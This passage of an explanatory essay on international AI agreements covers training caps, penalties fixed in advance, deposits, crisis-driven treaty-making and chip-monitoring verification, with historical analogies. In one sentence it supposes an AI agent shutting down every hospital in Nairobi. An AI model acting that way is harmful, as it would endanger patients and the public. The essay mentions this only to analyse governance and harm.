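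The design also favours the leading states. If the talks fail and nobody agrees to an extension, the cap expires, so a government that wants to resume unlimited training only has to wait. Finke mentions a variation in which a chosen group of parties could approve the next phase, but that group would surely include the United States and China and probably not Kenya. Smaller states can protect themselves by setting their own concessions, such as data-centre permits, to expire on the same day as the cap.

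### Penalties fixed in advance

If the parties cannot improve the chance of detection, they can raise the penalty. With a 10% chance of detection, L has to be 100 instead of 40. Writing the penalty into the agreement also means Kenya does not have to recruit allies during a dispute.

False alarms limit how far this can go. If honest conduct also brings punishment 5% of the time, L must rise to 200. An honest state would then expect to lose 10 to mistaken punishment, as much as it could have gained by cheating. It would sign only if the agreement were worth more than that. The parties could reduce the harm from false alarms by responding in steps: questions after the first alarm, an inspection if the answers are poor, and the loss of benefits if the state refuses the inspection. But each step gives a cheating state more time.

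Someone also has to impose the penalty. Finke finds that under existing proposals, a violation would mostly lead to sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council, where both leading states have a veto. Reputation would then be the main reason to comply. Other researchers have suggested that the parties jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt training by withholding its key. This would work without a court, but it needs equipment that Finke assumes will not be available, and the United States is very unlikely to give a key to a smaller state such as Sierra Leone.

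A deposit is more practical. Under the agreement that ended the Tehran hostage crisis in 1981, $1 billion of Iran's money went into an account to pay American claimants who won their cases before a tribunal in The Hague. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. It accepted these terms because the United States had frozen its assets, and no smaller state has comparable leverage over the United States. But a government that licenses a data centre could require a deposit from the company and let an arbitrator decide when to pay it out.

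### Waiting for a crisis

Some analysts doubt that the leading states will accept any of this before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, argue that rapid progress "may only become possible" once governments and companies can no longer ignore the consequences of doing nothing. A crisis forces quick decisions and weakens those who would normally block them. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had held up. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, they created the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. In the model, an AI disaster would make cheating look less attractive and increase the penalties for it.

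Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the COVID-19 pandemic, which was urgent and worldwide but produced few lasting international rules or institutions. Governments disputed where the virus came from and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to durable rules if the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer equally, and respected experts and working institutions already exist in the field. An AI agent that shut down every hospital in Nairobi would hurt neither leading state. Even after a disaster in California, the two governments might spend months arguing about whose model had caused it.

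The best reply to the crisis argument is that fear does not make cheating easier to detect. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from outside each other's territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Talks in 1964 on freezing the number of missiles also failed. Coe and Vaynman argue that similar talks succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved enough to count missile silos. A crisis may bring a treaty sooner, but the treaty will probably be limited to what the parties can check.

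A crisis is not always necessary, either. War on the Rocks concludes from a range of historical cases that arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer periods. The incidents of 2026 fell far short of a catastrophe, but they were followed by formal questions from the EU, a US-China incident channel and evaluators inside two leading companies. None of these gives a smaller state a binding promise from Washington or Beijing, so the harder commitments may still require a crisis.

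Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements now, with the main duties and red lines already settled and separate modules for different kinds of emergency. Governments were able to agree fairly quickly in 2016 to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration because an American-led draft had been ready for years. States without a draft of their own would probably have to accept one written by others.

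Verification also needs to be prepared in advance. Public attention may last only a few months after a disaster, but a tamper-proof device for monitoring chips could take two to five years to develop. If nobody has built one before a disaster happens, negotiators will have to do without it.
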